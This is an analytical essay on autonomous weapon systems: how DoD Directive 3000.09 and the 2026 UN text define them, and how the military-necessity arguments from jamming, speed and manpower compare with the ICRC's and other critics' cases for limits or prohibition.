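# Jammed Communications, Machine-Speed Combat and the Military Pressure toward Autonomous Weapons

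## How weapons are controlled and what makes one autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by a human operator. This definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which was first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Weapons that fit it have been in service since about 1980, mainly as a last defence against incoming missiles. The current debate is about using them far more widely. Military planners point to jamming that cuts the radio links between drones and their pilots, missiles that leave a crew seconds to react, drones too numerous for human pilots to control, and rivals who may automate first. They conclude that some weapons will have to attack targets that no person has individually approved.

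### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to checking the damage a kill chain. Sari (2026), *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes NATO's seven-step version for targets that appear at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Five simpler steps are enough here: detect, identify, decide, strike and assess.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone flies over a wood and its camera picks up an object among the trees. The first step is detection, which either a person watching the video or a piece of software can do. The next is identification, which means establishing whether the object is a vehicle, what kind, and whose. NATO doctrine calls for "positive identification" just before an attack, meaning reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military objective. A commander then decides whether the law permits an attack,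 what harm it might do to civilians nearby, and whether the vehicle is worth the munition. This step includes authorization, which is a person's permission to attack either one particular target or a defined class of targets. A good part of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether permission for a class is enough. During the strike, a person may still be able to steer the weapon or abort the attack before impact. Afterwards, someone assesses the result and decides whether to strike again.

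In a planned operation, people also act well before any of this. Political leaders approve the kinds of target, staff officers check the candidates, and some places go on a no-strike list. Sari concludes that target selection is a gradual narrowing of candidates and that people do the early part of it, even with an autonomous weapon. The weapon compares its sensor readings with a target profile that people wrote, so the phrase "selects its own targets" is misleading if it suggests that the machine chooses freely. The weapon does the last part without people, establishing that a particular object fits the profile at that time and place and then attacking it.

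### Three categories and a loop

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can do much else by itself, such as tracking and ranking targets, timing the shot and steering to impact. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive treats this as a kind of autonomous weapon.

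Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, annotated the new text in Scharre (2023), *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He considers the new definition of a "specific target group" the most significant clarification. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but all tanks of a certain model do not, so a weapon that searches for that model is autonomous. The distinction is still hard to apply. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, gives the example of a brigade that launches drones at a tank formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

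Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary, in which the "loop" is the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until that person approves. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks unless that person stops it. Out of the loop means that nobody intervenes after activation. The *Just Security* article matches "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, but only roughly. For example, a homing missile that a captain fires at a chosen ship is semi-autonomous even if the captain is in the loop only when choosing the target and nobody can influence the missile after launch.

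The loop phrases also obscure what happens when the operator doesn't respond. A weapon with a person in the loop will not attack without a response, but one with a person on the loop will. So a supervised weapon that loses contact with its supervisor has nobody in or on the loop, unless its designers have provided for that case.

### Four weapons

The first example is an ordinary FPV (first-person view) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through its own camera and that usually carries explosives. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, count three to six people involved in hitting one target with one such drone. There is a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether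 to attack. People carry out or direct every step, so the drone is not autonomous in any sense. The directive arguably does not apply to it, since the Pentagon left out munitions that an operator guides by hand.

The same drone can be fitted with tracking software. The pilot finds a vehicle, marks it on the screen and locks on. The onboard computer then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot's picture goes dark. This function, called terminal guidance, makes the drone semi-autonomous under the directive, which lists it by name among the permitted functions, provided that an operator selects the target. People still detect and identify the target and decide whether to attack, but if the link fails in the final seconds, the pilot may be unable to call the attack off. If engineers change the software so that it picks out a vehicle without the pilot, the drone becomes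 an autonomous weapon, even though its motors and camera are unchanged.

The third weapon is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire 20-millimetre gun that protects warships against missiles that have got past the other defences. According to the US Navy, it performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment, which covers all five steps. The crew decides when to put the gun in automatic mode and can stop it, so it is an operator-supervised weapon. The US Department of Defense fact sheet *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* dates the navy's tests at sea to 1977 and the start of production to 1978, and Sari dates the gun's entry into service to 1980.

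The last is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles and waits for a target) dating from the early 1990s. Gregory Allen describes it in a 2022 CSIS commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In its autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, listening for radio emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars. When it finds a match, it homes in on the source and attacks. People choose the area and fill the library before launch, but afterward they are out of the loop and nobody confirms the target. The American HARM missile also homes in on radar emissions, but when a crew fires one at a particular radar it has already identified, Sari does not count the missile as selecting the target. The seeker works on the same principle in both weapons, and the category depends on whether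 a person picked the radar.

So both the gun and the loitering munition were selecting targets decades before modern AI, whose rise Scharre dates to 2012 and the spread of deep learning. Allen stresses that the Pentagon's definitions don't mention machine learning, because ordinary software is enough for some of these tasks. Such software suits them because few harmless objects approach a warship at the speed of a missile, and a military radar can be identified by its signal. Sari notes that forces have so far used such systems mainly against objects like missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. This history shows that armed forces have long accepted machines selecting targets under those conditions. It is much weaker evidence about targets such as a vehicle in a wood, which could belong to a farmer.

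### Losing the operator and losing the way

A drone uses radio for two separate purposes, control and navigation, which discussions of jamming often confuse. The control link carries commands from the operator to the drone and returns video and status readings. For satellite navigation, such as the American GPS, the drone only receives signals. It picks up timing signals from several satellites and calculates its position from the differences in their arrival times. An enemy transmitter can drown out either the control link or the navigation signals and leave the other intact.

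If the drone loses satellite navigation, it can no longer determine its position and may drift or miss. But a pilot who still has the video feed can follow roads and rivers, and onboard software can estimate the position from motion sensors or by comparing the ground below with a stored map. None of these remedies changes who selects the target, so, as Allen points out in his CSIS commentary, autonomy in guidance and navigation is irrelevant to the directive, even though officials who announce "more autonomy" in a missile sometimes mean only this kind.

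If the control link fails instead, the drone may still know its position to within a few metres, but no one can see through its camera, approve a target or abort. This is usually called communications denial, and jamming, terrain, distance or damage can cause it. Bondar and Mande call the dependence on the link a "tether" and write that most of today's uncrewed systems fall out of the sky or drift off course once it is cut.

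The four weapons depend on a communications link to very different degrees. The piloted FPV drone needs its link until impact, and the one with terminal guidance needs it until the pilot has locked on. The Harpy needs no confirmation after launch, and the Phalanx has its crew aboard the same ship. A cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an operator either, but it is not autonomous, because people chose the target location beforehand. A lost link becomes a reason for autonomy in the directive's sense when the target moves or had not been found at launch, because the weapon itself then has to identify the target and decide whether to attack it.

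### What the US directive requires

The 2023 directive, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026, neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Senior officers have misunderstood this. Allen quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement, and a four-star general who believed something similar about lethal attacks on people. Allen writes that the colonel was "simply wrong". He was discussing the 2012 text, but Scharre confirms that the revision did not change the core definition or the central requirement.

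That requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has not specified which levels are appropriate. According to the *Just Security* article, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting in which a weapon operates.

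The US Department of Defense normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or get further input from the operator. Scharre reads this as ruling out weapons without limits in time and geography. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vessels and vehicles against very fast or overwhelmingly numerous attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. A gun like the Phalanx clearly qualifies for this second exemption. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Even with these exceptions, the rules have force. Allen reported in 2022 that no part of the department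 had even tried to take a weapon through the senior review, and he took this as proof of how demanding it was.

### Why the definitions are in dispute

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons a future rule would cover, including weapons that armies already own. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) distinguish a "standard" view, close to the Pentagon's, from "demanding" views, which require something more like understanding. The standard view covers missile interceptors and, read literally, even landmines, which the Pentagon excludes by name. Britain used to hold a demanding view. Its 2017 doctrine reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that Britain chose this definition so that it could make that declaration.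 The Phalanx gun was autonomous under the American definition but not under the British one, since British diplomats argued in 2018 that it can detect a target by parameters that people set but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning.

States have since moved closer to a shared definition. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In the wording that Lundgren and Wood quote, a system qualifies if it can identify, select and engage a target with deadly effect without its operator's involvement. The chair of the United Nations expert group stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. The definition excludes a weapon if people have determined the specific group of targets, but covers one that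 picks its targets from a class that people have only named.

This is hard to reconcile with how some armed forces describe their equipment. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, though its operators approve each attack. Just Security treats it as semi-autonomous in practice because of how people operate it, but by the chair's test it would seem to be autonomous. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states not to narrow the draft definition, which it regards as the foundation for every later rule. Lundgren and Wood think the agreed wording is still too broad, since a weapon built to hit only objects can also kill people when debris falls on a town.

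Experts also disagree about whether software that directs weapons counts as an autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande propose that the Pentagon's definition should cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is a program that directs munitions. They have in mind orchestration software, which merges sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. They argue that the choice of what to strike is moving from the drone to this software, so a definition applied only to drones will miss it. Much of the legal literature classifies such programs as decision support because, Sari explains, they cause no physical damage themselves and at least one human decision comes between their output and any use of force.

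The two positions are close. Recent drafts of the UN text describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components, and on Sari's reading the critical functions can lie in either. If a force removed the human decision between a targeting program and the drones it commands, the program and drones together would already meet the definition. Bondar and Mande would also scrutinize the program itself, whichever drones it commanded. Under either approach, a program would not count as a weapon while a person still approves each of its recommendations, even if, as Sari warns can happen, that person merely confirms what the software proposes.

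## The case that autonomy is a military necessity

The usual argument for autonomous weapons is that armed forces will soon have little choice. It rests on four claims about war against a capable enemy:

1. The enemy will cut the links between weapons and their operators.
2. Some engagements will end before a person can decide anything.
3. Armies will have far more weapons than people to fly them and approve their attacks.
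4. Rivals will hand decisions to machines whatever one's own side does.

If all four are true, an army that insists on human approval for every attack is at a serious disadvantage against one that doesn't. Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) put this bluntly in the Foreign Affairs essay *The Autonomous Battlefield*, writing that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." Petraeus is a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. Many advocates also want to take their own soldiers out of danger, for humanitarian as well as practical reasons.

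### From missile defence to hyperwar

The idea is older than the drone war in Ukraine. In 2001 the US Army War College's quarterly published Thomas Adams's article *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*. By 2015 a version of the idea had reached the Pentagon's leadership. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was promoting the Third Offset Strategy, which relied on AI and autonomy to restore an American lead that Russia and China were eroding with their own guided weapons.

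In a speech that December, published as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, he argued for letting machines act in air defence because the time available for an engagement keeps shrinking. His example was Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where an incoming missile will land and holds fire if it will hit empty ground.

Work did not want machines to choose people as targets. In his 2016 Brussels speech, *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he argued that no human could sort out sixty incoming missiles, but he ruled out a weapon that surveys a group of people and picks one to shoot. He also insisted that humans would always make the decisions on lethal force. Automatic missile defence fits that rule only if switching the system on counts as the decision, which seems to be what he had in mind. The NZ Herald reported that, at a Washington Post event the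 same year, he said the United States would delegate authority only for things that happen faster than humans can react, and named cyber and electronic warfare.

Work was less precise in his terms than in his policy. In the December speech he called one part of the plan "semi-autonomous weapons" hardened against electronic attack, and a few minutes later he called the same part "autonomous weapons". His department's directive treats these as different categories.

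John R. Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, went much further in a 2017 article that introduced many officers to the word "hyperwar". Work had treated machine speed as an exception for a few kinds of defence, but they expected it to become normal. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes their picture of swarms on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, all deciding in real time without people. Husain and Allen describe the main result as "the minimization of human decision-making" in most of the processes of waging war. They were forecasting and had no such war to observe. In *AI Will Change War* (2021), they still expected hyperwar to reduce human control over most decisions, but they also wanted AI systems to be safer and easier to explain.

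### The four premises today

Advocates can now cite the war in Ukraine. When Work spoke in 2015, Russian forces were already jamming GPS in eastern Ukraine, and Ukrainian drones were falling from the sky. Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukrainian crews now routinely launch drones knowing that they will lose the control link within minutes, and that drones on both sides increasingly rely on onboard programs when this happens. Owen Daniels of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, draws on this experience to advise US military planners in *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (2026). He wants US forces to presume that they will have poor connectivity or none in most future operations, since an enemy can jam radios, attack networks and destroy satellites.

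The argument about speed has a defensive and an offensive version. Work made the defensive one in a 2015 onstage interview, which the Pentagon published as *Reagan Defense Forum*, when he spoke of missiles arriving at Mach 6, or roughly two kilometres a second. A crew that first detected such a missile 30 kilometres away would have about fifteen seconds. The offensive version concerns the time an army needs to organize an attack, as staff officers draw up options, a commander deliberates, and orders pass down to the people steering the drones. Petraeus and Flanagan expect formations of machines, working within limits that a commander has set, to skip most of those steps and strike before the enemy can react. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, similarly argues in Noema's *AI & Drones* that the advantage lies in seeing, deciding, striking and updating faster than the adversary. The defensive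 version is stronger, because the missile's flight time sets a deadline that nobody can extend. In an attack, the deadline depends on how quickly the enemy moves, and a slow decision may only mean a missed opportunity.

The shortage of people follows from the price of drones. In *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (2024), Schmidt and Mark Milley, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff until 2023, put an FPV drone at as little as $500 and note that ten can immobilize a $10 million tank. They also argue that Taiwan and its allies could stop an invasion only by hitting an enormous number of landing craft in a very short time, perhaps with uncrewed systems alone. Petraeus and Flanagan give an estimate of 200,000 remote-controlled drones launched each month in Ukraine. Multiplying that figure by the three to six people who, by Bondar and Mande's count, take part in one FPV strike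 would overstate the number of people needed, because a crew can fly many missions. Still, more drones need more crews unless software takes over some of the work, and Bondar and Mande see software as the only solution. They also doubt that human operators could keep up with the data and the pace of decisions even if there were enough of them.

Defenders also have to deal with large numbers of incoming weapons. In October 2025 Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities, nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile. Milley and Schmidt point out that older air defences were not designed to shoot down hundreds of objects at once, so defenders facing such attacks are short of both people and time.

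As for rivals, Work guessed in 2015 that authoritarian governments, which distrust their own people, would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions", as he believed Soviet planners had. Milley and Schmidt point to China, whose military has built an AI commander with supreme authority in virtual war games. They write that Beijing doesn't let AI make such choices in live situations but may eventually. Bondar and Mande are more concerned about Russia, which they think learns from every engagement of its fielded autonomous systems. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," they warn. They are not quite consistent about Russia's progress. Early in their paper they write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, though Russia has come closest, but near the end they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

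Several of these advocates would profit if armies accepted the argument. Schmidt has disclosed that he is a longtime investor in defence technology and, in *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025), that he has stakes in companies supplying drones to Ukraine. Palmer Luckey founded the weapons maker Anduril and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), argues that an AI arsenal could prevent a third world war. Defence and AI companies supported Daniels's report, though he alone is responsible for its conclusions. These interests are a reason to check the claims against evidence from people without a financial stake, but they don't make the premises false, and Ukrainian officers fighting the war hold much the same view.

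### Taking soldiers out of danger

Work expressed this motive by saying that if the first thing through a breach in ten years' time was not a robot, "shame on us". Bondar and Mande cite a more recent case, in which the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue the two crew members of an F-15E fighter lost over Iran on 2 April 2026. They think it makes economic and moral sense to send robots to the front and pull people back, first to remote-control stations and eventually to a supervisory role.

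The need for autonomy is more urgent for Ukraine. Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She found no written strategy, but broad agreement that the central aim is to remove soldiers from direct combat. She calls this an "existential necessity" because Russia has many more people to send. Soldiers can also learn to operate a drone with autonomous functions in between half an hour and a day, rather than the extensive flight hours they once needed.

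Milley and Schmidt hope automation will also save civilians, particularly in cities, but they concede that the casualties in Gaza and Ukraine cast doubt on the idea that war is becoming less deadly.

Protecting soldiers is a strong argument for uncrewed weapons but, by itself, a weak one for making them autonomous, because a pilot at a distant control station is about as safe as a supervisor there. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered every machine by remote control. Autonomy becomes relevant when remote control fails, and moving pilots further back for safety can make failure more likely, because the signal is weaker and easier to jam over a longer distance. Charter97, a Belarusian news site, quotes Schmidt as writing that Ukraine planned to station its drone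 pilots even further from the front in 2026.

### Three conclusions

"Autonomy is necessary" can mean at least three things. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes AI drones for dozens of Ukrainian units, distinguished them in an interview for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Software can let a drone do any of three things without a human: navigate, fly to a target, or choose the target. Under the American directive, only the last makes the drone an autonomous weapon.

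His own product, the Lupynis, flies to a target that a person has chosen. In a test that NPR watched, a pilot locked the drone onto an old car a colleague was driving along a dirt road, then let go of the control stick and let the onboard computer take over. The head of the test team said that such drones are useful because they are hard to jam, and that humans select the target.

Jamming is a much stronger argument for some of these uses than for others. If a weapon loses satellite signals, better navigation is enough, and Work mentioned in 2015 that the Pentagon was modifying a bomb to fly without GPS. If the control link is cut after lock-on, terminal guidance is enough, as in Daniels's example of a system that keeps track of a target after losing its operator. The weapon would need to choose a target itself only if nobody could pick one before the link failed. Even then, not attacking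 is an option, so an advocate of letting the weapon choose also has to show that a missed attack is worse than the risk of a mistaken one.

The speed argument applies much more directly to choosing targets. Terminal guidance doesn't help a crew that has no time to select an incoming missile as a target, so the defensive system has to select it. But that reasoning covers only incoming weapons. Extending it to vehicles or soldiers requires accepting Petraeus and Flanagan's claim that fleeting chances on the battlefield matter enough to give up human approval of each target.

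If an army is short of skilled pilots, automated navigation and terminal guidance will reduce the need for them, and a person can still approve each target. A shortage of people supports letting weapons choose their own targets only if there are too few people to approve targets in time. Even then, a commander might first try approving targets in groups.

Ukraine has perhaps the best claim to be acting out of necessity, yet its defence ministry's rules still prohibit fully autonomous operation, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026). Bondar found that Ukrainian forces want as much autonomy as possible, with human input limited to the decision to engage. Practice may already have gone further than the rules allow. The UNITED24 article also relays a Ukrainian drone engineer's account of ten quadcopters that flew toward Russian positions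 near Bakhmut two years earlier with no link to an operator and killed soldiers there.

Petraeus and Flanagan want weapons to choose targets within limits. In their example, a commander authorizes machines to strike a class of targets, enemy armoured vehicles moving in a defined corridor, but requires a person to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. They would leave decisions about escalation, and about whether a strike serves its political purpose, to people. Milley and Schmidt, who expect autonomous weapons to dominate future wars, also want military AI to stay "under human command", but they don't explain whether a person would have to approve each attack.

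The behaviour of rivals adds pressure to copy whatever gives the other side an advantage, whichever of the three uses that is. The strength of that pressure depends on whether delegation performs better. In 2015 Work argued that automated systems rely on algorithms built from old data, while a thinking enemy keeps changing its strategy, and he expected people working with machines to beat machines alone. If he was right, a rival that removes its people from the decision weakens its own forces, and copying it would be a mistake.

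## The cases for advance limits, for doubt and for prohibition

Critics dispute the necessity argument on different grounds. Some former Pentagon officials agree that communications links will fail but deny that human authority must end when they do. Analysts of the fighting in Ukraine doubt that machines can yet do enough of the work. Humanitarian organizations want people to keep making certain decisions to kill, even if that is a military disadvantage.

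### Authority given in advance

Michael Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the human decision that matters comes before launch. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, agrees that unreliable communications make autonomous weapons increasingly critical. But he doesn't think commanders give up authority when they use a weapon without a communications link, because a commander who makes an informed decision to authorize an attack has exercised judgment and remains answerable for the result.

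Horowitz builds his case from weapons already in service. He counts both the commander's permission to use the Phalanx gun and the operator's decision to switch it to automatic mode as human judgment. In a jammed area, a fighter pilot might launch a missile that turns on its seeker, looks for an enemy aircraft with image-recognition software and attacks what it finds. Nobody could overrule it after launch. Horowitz sees the same human decisions here as with the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, and thinks the only difference is a smarter seeker. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, which would be very hard to test because it would meet so many kinds of targets and circumstances. As a rule of thumb, he thinks the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use such weapons without weakening accountability.

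He added in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that a missile homing in on a radar gets no human supervision after launch, even if the radar is on top of a school. Armed forces have accepted this since the 1980s.

The comparison with older missiles works for recall but less well for target selection. A pilot normally fires an AIM-120 at a particular aircraft, while the imagined missile would select an aircraft on its own. The commander would have approved a target description and a search area, so the argument depends on how narrowly both are defined.

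In practice this comes close to what Petraeus and Flanagan want. The commander they describe, who frees machines to strike armoured vehicles in one corridor, is also giving authority in advance. They think an army must give up case-by-case approval to win, whereas Horowitz thinks armies never had the control they fear losing. For the same reason he defends Washington's opposition to the phrase "meaningful human control". He writes that many guided weapons already in use, and every unguided one, would fail that standard.

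Others go further and argue that approving each attack can be a worse safeguard than setting limits beforehand. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a law-of-war commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that such approval works only under the conditions that jamming removes. It adds that even where the communications link survives, an operator who approves machine-generated targets within seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement and stop fixating on what an operator can do once the weapon is active.

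Scharre's support is more guarded. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, he writes that autonomy is not inherently illegal or unethical, but that armed forces need rules if their weapons are to work as intended. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that autonomous weapons might be fine for some battlefield uses, but that human control is really important where a fight could escalate.

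### Doubts about what the machines can do

If software can do only a small part of an attack, deciding what to delegate is less pressing than the advocates suggest. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, Kateryna Stepanenko (2025) concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. She distinguishes narrow trained functions from the ability to choose targets and adapt to a changing battlefield. Software could navigate without GPS, recognize an image or hold a lock on a target, but an operator still had to identify the target, and people had to retrain the software for unfamiliar surroundings. Both armies meanwhile focused on drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, a simple way to avoid jamming that keeps the pilot in control.

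The report describes the situation in June 2025, and Stepanenko expected both sides to keep improving. She also relayed an account of a Russian drone that supposedly could strike without an operator's approval. Her evidence gives good reason to call the revolution premature at that time, but much less reason to draw conclusions about what drones can do eighteen months later.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make a more durable case for doubt in their 2022 article *Prediction and Judgment*. They treat machine learning as a way of making predictions, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a picture is a tank. A decision also needs good data and judgment, by which they mean settling what matters and how much. As machines make prediction easier, data and human judgment become more valuable. Both good data and clear judgment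 are hard to find in war, because the enemy hides and deceives and one's own side may disagree about its aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to bring more friction and controversy, and they doubt the forecasts of rapid robotic wars.

Suppose software is 90 percent sure that an object is an enemy tank and not a tractor. Firing is worthwhile on average only if hitting a tractor would do less than nine times as much harm as hitting a tank would do good. The software can estimate the probability, but someone has to judge how bad killing a farmer would be compared with the good of destroying a tank.

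The person who judges could be a commander who sets the threshold the day before, which is Horowitz's position. Goldfarb and Lindsay give a strong reason to think that people must judge, but a weaker one to think they must do it at the moment of the strike. Judging in advance works as long as the situation when the weapon arrives resembles the one the commander had in mind.

The doubters also worry about budgets. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, warns against using unmanned weapons to justify having fewer troops, though it does not dismiss the search for better ones. An army that cut troops based on a forecast of what these weapons could do would not learn how accurate the forecast was until a war had begun.

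### A mistake in Khowst

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a judgment that Ray Ramos made as a Ranger platoon leader during a fight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. His platoon had been in action for twenty hours, had taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. When his snipers, looking through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, Ramos authorized them to fire.

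They fired on the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

Ramos writes that software combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions might have changed the outcome, and he would welcome it as long as it only informs the person in charge. He objects to letting software make the decision in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Soldiers work out intentions from context and behaviour, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. In his words, "AI computes; it does not judge." He rejects the view, which he attributes to Eric Schmidt among others, that more data and computing power will close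 the gap.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace. This is nearly the same as Horowitz's rule about clean battlefields, but Horowitz allows that large advances in AI could change the answer on land, while Ramos thinks AI "structurally cannot" replace a person there.

One reply is that Ramos, by his own account, got it wrong despite having human judgment, elite soldiers and air support. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a legal scholar, objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized human who perceives accurately and understands rationally. Few people fit that description after twenty hours of fighting. The research organization CNA (2018) recommends that diplomats focus less on human control as a process and more on the outcome of fewer mistaken attacks. Horowitz told Schneider that if a weapon hits its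 intended target more reliably than "the 18-year-old on their fifth cigarette", and a person remains accountable for it, the ethical arguments against it are not very persuasive.

This reply is right that human judgment is unreliable, but the Khowst case does not show that a machine would have done better. The radio intercepts, the snipers and the machine gunners all led Ramos toward the same conclusion, and software working from the same reports would probably have reached it too. If the software had also had the location of every friendly soldier, it could have warned him, but that warning would be just as useful with a person making the final decision.

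Other cases give evidence both for and against relying on a human check. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft even though people were in the loop. Scharre blames this partly on automation that left the operators unable to understand how the system worked, so a human check can fail because of the machine it is supposed to check. He also told 80,000 Hours about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose screen showed five American nuclear missiles in September 1983. Petrov knew that the satellite system was new, thought that five missiles made no sense as a first strike, and learned that ground radars had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction, although he later put the odds that the alarm was false at fifty-fifty. A program might have lacked the knowledge that led him to distrust the alarm. Finding out whether people or machines make fewer mistakes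 would require comparing their error rates under the same conditions, and a few memorable incidents don't provide that comparison.

### The case for prohibition

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Yuval Shany makes a moral case against autonomous weapons "even if they outperform humans" in following the rules of war.

Yet most of the campaign for prohibition seeks to ban only some autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning weapons whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do, and weapons that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under strict limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, for a limited time and over a limited area. Users would have to be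 able to supervise and deactivate them as far as feasible, and where that is impossible the weapons would have to be able to destroy or disable themselves. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots, also wants to ban weapons that target people, along with those that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

#### Law

The ICRC bases its proposal on the duties that the laws of war already place on people. Whoever launches an attack must judge whether it is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, that person must make the judgment at activation, because nobody intervenes afterward, and it must cover every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and period in which it is active. A person can judge this responsibly only if very little is likely to change during that period.

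An enemy warship will still be a military objective an hour later. An ordinary building becomes one only in particular circumstances, and people are harder still to classify. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded may no longer be attacked. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on motive. In the ICRC's example, someone who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is a lawful target, but someone who steals them for personal gain is not. Sensors can detect that a person is carrying a rifle, but not why.

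The ICRC and Horowitz both accept that a commander can authorize an attack in advance, but they disagree about how much the authorization may cover. Horowitz discusses an uncrewed aircraft that hunts enemy bombers. It would attack objects that are military by nature, mostly far from civilians, but the ban on unpredictable weapons could still cover it because it uses image-recognition software, and the ICRC considers machine learning a likely source of unpredictability. That worry is strongest for software that keeps learning after launch. Engineers can test a fixed model extensively, though an enemy will look for conditions they missed. The corridor in Petraeus and Flanagan's example would more clearly fail the ICRC's test if it contained a hospital, even with their rule that a person must confirm targets near it.

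The ICRC also argues that an attacker cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that the chosen weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If a slower weapon was feasible and would have let a person prevent civilian harm, the law may require the slower weapon. This counts mainly against the speed argument for offensive weapons, since a crew under missile attack may have no slower option.

#### Dignity

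The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* names human agency, human dignity and moral responsibility as the core ethical concerns, and finds them most acute when the targets are people. A soldier who may lawfully shoot can still decide not to, but a weapon that fires whenever its sensors match a profile removes that choice and may kill someone without anyone having made a decision about that person. *Crimes of Dispassion* warns that systematic violence was a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide, so a machine's lack of anger is not necessarily reassuring.

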